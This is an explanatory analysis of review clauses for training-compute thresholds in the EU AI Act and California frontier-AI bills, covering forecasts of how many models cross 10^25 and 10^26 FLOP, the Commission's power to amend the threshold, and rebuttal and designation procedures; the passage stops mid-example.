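# Built-in review clauses for compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California frontier bills

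## What a compute threshold is, and why a fixed one covers more models each year

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the law applies to an AI model or its developer. Legislators in the European Union and California have used these thresholds to limit their strictest duties to the most capable models. Because developers use more computation every year, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Legislators have therefore added review clauses, which require or allow a designated body to revisit the threshold.

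The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is in that category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend this threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It would have required a state agency to issue regulations on the compute threshold every year. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26 operations. A state department reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes.

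### Training compute as a filter

Training a model means running data through a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting them to improve the output. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second, which is how chip makers quote processor speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rated speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s running for a year, and 10^26 would take ten times as many.

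Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's danger, which is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better guides, but regulators find them much harder to obtain, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, and has good reason to do so when the run costs millions of dollars. A law can therefore attach duties, such as protection against theft, to the training run as well as to the finished product. The company that rents out the processors can also check the figure without seeing the data or the design.

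Using more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting processors for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on a price assumption they call rather optimistic. A high threshold therefore excludes university groups and most start-ups. A developer can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods that produces a weaker model. A score on a particular benchmark would be easier to manipulate.

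Training compute is only loosely linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (roughly, its prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because none of these links is tight, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy." Improvements that developers make after the main training run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes newer methods that raise capability by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

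Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch some harmless models, but every extra model means more work for the developer and the regulator, so growth in the number of models covered matters.

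### How fast the number falls behind

Epoch AI, a non-profit that keeps public databases of training runs, estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, it gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x a year. Developers have increased compute by linking more chips together, training for longer and buying better chips.

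In July 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold of 10^25 covered only the leading models at the time. They knew of one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, with officially reported training compute above 10^25, and a few others that probably exceeded it. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4, which is 50 times the EU threshold. The threshold is now well below the frontier, even though it has not been amended.

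Falling hardware prices also allow new developers to reach a fixed threshold. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which halves the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computation about every 1.7 years. The argument that a threshold spares small developers therefore weakens over time, which Heim and Koessler give as one reason for raising a threshold.

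In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used these trends to forecast how many models would cross each threshold. As of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 2 exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute available for AI work. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, and a separate analysis projected growth of 3.4x a year for AI work of all kinds. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which yields a median of 4.1x. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for research experiments and running models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the 2017 to 2023 pattern. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth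 as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
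| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median estimates are that 22 new models cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When Kumar and Manning ran their forecasting model over 2020 to 2023, its intervals contained every observed count, but this is a weaker test because they had fitted the model to data from those same years.

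The number of regulated models could also differ from these counts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, for instance, and that video generators may fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Companies that modify someone else's model might add to the total. The database covers only notable models, which biases the medians downwards, especially for sizes far below the frontier.

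Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25. The list has 33, plus 22 that its researchers believe fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from about May 2025, so the list can be used to check only the start of the forecast. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of 24 for the end of 2024. The list has nine more five months later, and at that pace the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches their median forecast. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

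There is less evidence for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. This is consistent with a forecast of 32 additions in the year, but also with many other forecasts.

A second projection points to faster growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses investment in the largest training run to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold needs either more capacity or a threshold that can be adjusted over time.

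The last column of the table shows one such moving threshold. Kumar and Manning imagine a regulator that looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. The median count stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, largely because they assume that developers will keep spreading compute around the largest run much as they did before. If many more companies train near the frontier, the count will rise under this rule too. The rule makes sense if the newest and largest models are the worrying ones, but less sense if a given level of capability stays dangerous however common it becomes.

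### Two meanings of "updating"

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^25 and wants to update it two years later. Assume that the largest training run grows 5x a year, and that algorithmic progress (improvements in method) cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year.

To keep the threshold at the same distance from the largest run, the regulator multiplies it by 5 twice, raising it to 2.5 × 10^26. To keep covering models of the same capability, the regulator divides it by 3 twice, lowering it to about 1.1 × 10^24. Each update fits its aim, but the two results differ by a factor of 225.

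The size of each move depends on the rate:

| Aim | Assumed yearly rate | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from the largest run | 4x | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| | 5x | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| | 6x | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Same capability | 1.6x | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| | 3x | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| | 6x | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| | 60x | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The upward answer barely depends on which estimate the regulator uses, but the downward answer varies by a factor of about 1,400. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at around 1.6x a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2x to 6x. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given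 capability score. A review by Epoch AI found estimates from about 1.1x to 300x, and its author committed only to "several times per year".

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The catch-up rate is the closest match for a threshold tied to capability, because the regulator wants to know how little compute a latecomer now needs to build what only the leaders could build two years ago. However, MIRI's 60x estimate rests on subjective weights for the different capability levels. Taken literally, it would also put the threshold far below 10^23 FLOP after two years, which is odd because the European Commission uses that level to decide whether a language-generating model counts as general-purpose at all.

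*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about lowering the threshold quickly. It attributes 88 per cent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that is right, better methods help developers of small models much less than the headline rates imply, and the compute needed to train a dangerous small model falls more slowly.

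*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. It adds that if one consumer graphics processor were ever enough to train such a model, regulation by compute would probably become infeasible.

Keeping the number fixed also changes the original policy over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the drop in compute needed for the same capability and as the gain in capability from the same compute. On the second measure, a model that only just crosses 10^25 FLOP is more capable each year. An unchanged threshold therefore covers more models, and more capable ones, while missing some models trained with less compute that are as capable as those it first covered.

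Evidence can also justify raising or lowering a threshold without a new estimate of these rates. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if closer study showed that models just above it posed little risk. They would consider lowering it if malicious users became more numerous or more capable, or if society adapted too slowly.

### Raising the number and widening coverage

Raising a threshold means increasing the number of operations, so the law covers fewer models than it would have under the old number. Widening coverage means bringing more models or developers under the law. A legislature or agency can do this by lowering the threshold or adding another criterion for coverage. Coverage also widens when the threshold stays the same while training runs grow.

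Raising a threshold does not necessarily reduce the number of models above it over time. Kumar and Manning estimate that 23 models were above the EU's 10^25 threshold at the end of 2024. Their median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 models, or 81 if the threshold were raised to 10^26. Even after a tenfold raise, more than three times as many models would be above the threshold as in 2024.

What a review clause can do about this depends first on whether the deciding body can change the number itself or only advise a legislature. The trigger for a review may be a fixed date or a judgement that the technology has changed. The clause may permit changes in both directions or only one, and may limit their size or bar changes to part of the definition. It also matters what happens if nobody acts, because if the old number stays in force, it covers more models as training runs grow.

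## The European Commission's power to amend the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Article 51(3) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold without a new law. It does so by delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects. The text does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, any minimum or maximum, or a date for changing it, so it stays at 10^25 until the Commission acts.

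### From 10^26 to 10^25

Negotiators settled both the 10^25 threshold and the Commission's power to amend it in a few weeks at the end of 2023. Parliament wanted to write requirements for foundation models (its term for large general-purpose models) directly into the law, while the Council preferred to let the Commission adjust requirements later. In November, Germany, France and Italy backed self-regulation through a code of conduct. They were under pressure from their own AI companies, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

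Spain, then chair of the Council, proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a note preparing governments for the final talks (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 28 November 2023). A model trained with more compute than that would have counted as having high-impact capabilities, and a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have counted as having a significant impact on the market. Meeting either criterion would have put the model in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission could have updated both thresholds.

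Nine days later the compute threshold for automatic classification was 10^25, according to a compromise document from the talks. The news site Euractiv reported on the document, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cites that report. The number of business users had moved to an annex of criteria for classifying models individually. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, negotiators reached this provisional deal in a 22-hour session, and it was close to the Commission's earlier compromise.

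The Spanish note gives no reason for 10^26. The first models with public estimates above 10^26 date from 2025, so a 10^26 threshold would probably have covered no models when negotiators agreed the Act.

The talks also changed the type of act used to amend the threshold. Spain's draft used implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of committees of member-state officials. In the same note, Spain told the other governments that implementing acts would give them more involvement, but that it would have to concede delegated acts to Parliament in some places. The agreed text, which Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces under an earlier numbering, uses delegated acts for the threshold, so both Parliament and the Council can block a change to it.

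### What the wording requires

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online copy, gives the wording as of 27 July 2026: the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary". This is a duty, whereas Spain's draft only "empowered" the Commission to amend them. However, the Commission makes the initial decision about whether a change is necessary.

Article 51(3) imposes a duty on the Commission but sets no deadline. The amending law of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, added one firmer and one looser power to adopt delegated acts under the same Act. The Commission "shall adopt" acts on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027. It "is empowered to adopt" acts on a list of codes for testing bodies, with neither a duty nor a deadline.

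The lack of a deadline makes the duty hard to enforce. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but in that case the legislators had set a deadline of 13 December 2013. Anyone who brought a similar case over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the judges that a change had become necessary, a technical judgement on which courts usually give the Commission wide discretion.

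A second oddity is that the Commission may amend the "thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 contains no number, only the two routes into the category, which are high-impact capabilities and an individual decision by the Commission. The wording is probably left over from drafting. In Spain's version, the Commission could update the thresholds "listed in the paragraphs above", which were the compute number and the number of business users. Negotiators removed the number of business users from the article but kept the plural, and in the final text "the paragraphs above" became "paragraphs 1 and 2".

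The slip leaves room for a broader reading. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, a law article on the Act's treatment of systemic risk, Carey (2025) takes the clause to mean that the Commission can amend the high-impact-capabilities criterion as well as the compute number. If so, the Commission could redefine the category itself, which is hard to reconcile with the Treaty limit on delegated acts. The narrower reading, that the Commission can amend only the compute number, avoids that difficulty. The Commission can also "supplement benchmarks and indicators" by adding other measures of capability alongside compute.

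Amendments are meant to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", which suggests that the compute threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The definition of high-impact capabilities, on which the presumption rests, suggests the same. Recital 111, one of the Act's numbered introductory explanations, defines them as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". If the largest run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to match the most advanced models, so the presumption that it does is probably wrong. Carey calls the definition recursive because it shifts whenever a better model appears.

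The text also supports lowering the threshold. The article gives two examples of developments that may require a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The first can justify lowering the threshold, and the second can justify raising it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability. If the risk depends on a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall over time to remain a strong predictor.

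Raising the threshold seems to fit the definition better, but nothing in the article or the recital rules out lowering it. Article 51(3) uses only the verb "amend". Legislators could have been more specific, as they were in the new power over the list of codes for testing bodies, where they spelled out the permitted changes as adding an entry, withdrawing one, or moving one to another category.

It is less clear whether the new threshold has to be a fixed number. The Commission might try to adopt a schedule of future increases, or a formula such as one tenth of the largest known training run, the moving rule Kumar and Manning tested in their forecasts. Either would arguably count as amending the threshold. But a formula would need a reliable public figure for the largest run, because a developer has to be able to tell before training whether the model will exceed the threshold.

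Recital 111 is the clearest sign that legislators expected the threshold to change. In it, they describe the threshold as "initial" and write that it "should be adjusted over time to reflect technological and industrial changes". This is slightly wider than the article, which mentions only technological developments. For example, a sharp rise in the number of companies able to afford a large training run fits more easily under industrial change. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own, so the recital's "should" does not set a timetable for amendments that the article provides for "when necessary".

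### How far the number can move

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also limits the Commission's power. Legislators can let the Commission amend or supplement only the "non-essential elements" of a law. As Carey explains, a delegated act therefore cannot change an essential element. Legislators must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Article 51(3) sets no numerical bounds, so its stated purpose has to be the main limit on the Commission.

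The Treaty doesn't define "essential", so the courts have had to. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice held that rules are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature. It annulled a Council decision on sea-border patrols, which had given border guards powers over people on intercepted ships. The Council's decision was an implementing measure under older rules, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to delegated acts.

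The vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson won a case on this ground in 2018, when the General Court annulled the Commission's delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The Commission had prescribed tests with an empty dust container, but the parent directive required labels to inform buyers about energy consumption during use. The court treated that requirement as an essential element of the directive. It ruled against the Commission for departing from what the legislators wanted the labels to do, regardless of the size of the difference in watts.

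These cases give the Commission a good deal of room to amend the compute threshold. Legislators called the number initial and expressly delegated the power to amend it, so it would be difficult to argue that 10^25 is itself essential. A tenfold increase would only restore the number that Spain proposed in 2023. Even a fiftyfold increase would only match the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

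The two-tier structure is more likely to be an essential element. Legislators chose to put basic duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable. If the Commission set the threshold so high that no foreseeable model could cross it, it would in effect repeal the presumption, and regulators would have to establish high-impact capabilities model by model. If it cut the threshold to 10^23, its own cut-off for general-purpose language models, nearly every such model would fall into the upper tier. Either change would replace the legislature's political choice, and a challenger could seriously argue that the Commission had altered an essential element.

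Between these extremes, the Commission's reasons probably matter more than the size of the change. The power exists to respond to technological developments, so a raise justified by the growth of training runs would fit that purpose, but one justified only by the cost of compliance for European companies would not. The same applies to a cut. Two days after the political agreement of 8 December, for example, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, urged the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act.

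Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, evidently thought the Commission could use this power to cut the threshold tenfold. He believed that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. He wanted the stricter duties to apply also to GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which in his view already posed systemic risks. He cited a study that put the cost of compliance for models of that size at roughly 1 per cent of development costs.

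These are reasons for the negotiators to have chosen a different threshold. Technology had not advanced in the two days since the agreement, so a cut on these grounds would have replaced their judgement with the Commission's. After several years of progress in training methods, the Commission could defend the same cut much more easily if it could show how much less compute a given capability required. Estimates of how quickly that requirement falls vary so widely that the evidence would be open to challenge.

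A member state, Parliament or the Council could ask the Court of Justice to annul a new threshold without showing any particular interest, but a developer would have to show that the change concerned it directly. A developer brought into the systemic-risk category by a lower threshold would have a much better chance of showing this than one objecting to a competitor's removal from the category.

### How long a change takes

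Article 97 sets the procedure for all delegated acts under the AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* requires the Commission to first consult experts designated by each member state. For the compute threshold, legislators also wanted the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. The experts advise but have no vote. The Commission also normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment.

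The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. An objection from either stops the act. Under the Treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can rewrite the act. If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 and Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only reject the act and hope the Commission would adopt a better one. If neither institution objects in time, the act enters into force. It can enter into force earlier if both tell the Commission they will not object.

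Article 97 sets no minimum time for the stages before adoption. Three months would be quick for drafting the act, consulting experts, collecting public comments and translating the text, and it assumes that the Commission already knows which number it wants. If these stages take three months, the whole process takes about six months, or nine with an extension. The last column below shows how much the largest training run would grow in the meantime at Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year.

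| Course of events | Before adoption (assumed) | Objection period | Total | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council both waive objection after a month | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1.7x |
| No objection and no extension | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.2x |
| Extension, then no objection | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 3.3x |

Six months is a reasonable minimum planning estimate for an amendment. Both institutions could grant an early waiver for a technical correction, but the threshold determines which companies carry the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, and governments fought over those duties in 2023. Agreeing on a number and gathering evidence for it could easily take longer than the formal steps.

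Carey argues that any revision of the threshold will be backward-looking, because the Commission has to base it on models that already exist. The delay adds to this problem. If the Commission set the threshold a certain distance below the largest training run, that gap would have more than doubled by the time the threshold took effect. The Commission could allow for this by setting the threshold higher at the outset, but it would then be relying on a forecast.

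The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before a period ends, which for the first period means by about the end of April 2029. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. A revocation takes effect the day after it is published, or on a later date it specifies, and does not affect delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 before losing the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26.

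If the Commission's power were revoked, only an ordinary amendment of the Act could change the threshold. An amendment need not be much slower than a contested delegated act. The Commission proposed the amending law of 2026 in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. But Parliament and the Council had an unusual reason to hurry, because important duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August. An amendment also lets them set the number themselves, whereas they can only veto a delegated act.

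### The Act's general reviews

Article 112 requires the Commission to review various parts of the Act on fixed dates, but does not mention the compute threshold in any of these reviews (European Commission, *Article 112*).

| Date | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses and the list of prohibited practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | High-risk areas, systems with extra transparency duties, supervision and governance |
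| By 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models |
| By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement |
| By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The Commission could consider the threshold in its 2029 review of the whole Act, but Article 112 does not require it to. The article explicitly mentions general-purpose models only in the review of energy-efficiency standards. The AI Office must also develop a method for assessing risk levels to guide these reviews. That method applies to the lists of high-risk uses, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties, but does not cover the classification of general-purpose models.

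The annual review's omission of the compute threshold is a little surprising. *Recital 174*, which accompanies and explains Article 112 and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the yearly check of the high-risk and prohibited lists to their implications for the Act's scope, which the threshold also affects. Legislators may have thought a standing duty to amend the threshold "when necessary" was enough.

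Article 97 requires the Commission to report on its delegated powers at least nine months before each five-year period of delegation ends. For the power to amend the threshold under Article 51(3), the first report is due by about the end of October 2028. This is the only dated report that must cover the delegation of that power, but Article 97 doesn't require the Commission to assess whether 10^25 is still the right number.

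Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but did not change Article 51 or Article 112. They postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended Article 97 only to add two new delegated powers, which have their own five-year period starting on 27 July 2026. The period for the compute threshold still runs from 1 August 2024.

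## How EU coverage can change while the number stays the same

Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. A model is in the systemic-risk category if it actually has those capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider (the Act's term for the company that places a model on the EU market) can therefore argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below it.

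Most of the detail on both routes comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can rewrite them without asking Parliament or the Council.

### A definition that moves with the frontier

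High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level is not fixed. A model that met the definition in 2023 might fall well short of it if released today.

The presumption stays where it is, so it probably covers more and more models that are well behind the best ones.

The definition does not specify how close a model must come to the most advanced models, or whether it must match them in every field or only in one, such as hacking. Read strictly, "match or exceed" covers a handful of models. The Commission uses a looser test, whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, and names no benchmark or score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research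 centre, addresses this problem, but the Commission has not committed to its answer.

A relative test is also an awkward way to control danger. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission accepts proof that a model lacks those capabilities as proof that it poses no systemic risk. A model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after better models appear, but its provider has a stronger case for removing it from the category.

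### What counts towards 10^25

Coverage also depends on how providers count compute. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission tells them to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation).

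The Commission notes that the list of exclusions may change. If the Commission began to count the parent model's compute, some small distilled models would cross the threshold even though the number had stayed the same.

If a provider trains its model further, the added compute counts towards that model's total, even after release. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider later adds another 3 × 10^24. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement, so a provider could honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

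### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, and the notification may be due before training ends. When notifying, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

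A provider whose model has fallen behind would normally argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider can also accept that its model is among the best but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not count safeguards towards this second argument, because it considers that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk and that the provider has to keep managing it.

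The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the provider has the burden of proof. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, also notes this.

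Technology's Legal Edge, the law firm DLA Piper's blog, notes that it is hard to prove that unexpected abilities have not emerged in a model and will not emerge later. This is a serious obstacle before training, when the provider has only forecasts. It is less of an obstacle for a finished model that trails on every major benchmark, although the Commission still has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

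The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. Each year, that margin becomes a weaker indicator of how the model ranks against others. A model at ten times the threshold would have been at or beyond the frontier in 2023, but it now has a fifth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

A provider that files arguments must still carry out risk assessments, report serious incidents and meet its other duties while it waits for a decision, even if its arguments are strong. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

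Rebuttal is better suited to keeping new models out of the category than to removing models that have since fallen behind. Article 52 lets a provider argue its case "with its notification", and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A provider might try again later, arguing that the definition is relative, but the Act gives an express right to request reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated.

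The word "exceptionally" further limits rebuttals. Legislators expected few models to cross the threshold without posing systemic risk. If the number stays at 10^25, rebuttals would have to become routine for the category to keep matching its definition. For each one, the provider would have to submit a file and the Commission would have to issue a reasoned decision.

### Designating a model below the threshold

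Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists these as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and other evaluations, and the numbers of business and individual users.

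It is debatable whether a large number of users is enough by itself to classify a model as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model can qualify through equivalent impact instead of equivalent capabilities, and Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a widely used model with mediocre capabilities could argue that it poses no systemic risk in the legal sense.

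Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that some risks, such as those from biases, become relevant once many people use a model, even if its capabilities are nowhere near the frontier. They propose measuring reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model, and having providers report that number once it passes a set level.

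The Commission could add such a measure to Annex XIII by delegated act, because Article 52(4) empowers it to specify and update the annex's criteria. This power is separate from its power to amend the 10^25 threshold. Changing the annex would not automatically extend coverage to any model, because the Commission would still have to designate each one.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An alert does not oblige it to act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in early June 2026, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea*, so the panel could not issue alerts during the first ten months that the duties for general-purpose models applied. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*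 lists model classification among the panel's subjects.

The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the Commission may decline. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The release of much better models would presumably count as a new reason, so a designated model has a clearer way to leave the category than one that entered through the presumption.

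The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(1) if its provider failed to submit a required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

### Modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission considers that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

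For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 17 times the threshold for a newly trained model. Few companies could afford a modification that large. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Two companies making the same modification to that model could therefore face thresholds that differ by a factor of 50, depending on whether they can find out or estimate its original compute.

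Modifying a model below the threshold can also create one above it. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with another 4 × 10^24. The company becomes a provider because the added compute is more than a third of the original. The Commission's counting rules also include the compute used to train the original model, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

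The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test, but expects more to meet it as companies spend more compute on them. Technology's Legal Edge reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) has quickly and materially changed some models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Because the fraction is only indicative, the Commission could already treat a company that modifies a model this way as a provider.

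### Two models, two procedures

Suppose that in late 2026 one company plans to train model A with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects it to be well behind the year's best models. Another company has trained model B with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matches the best models, perhaps through better methods or distillation.

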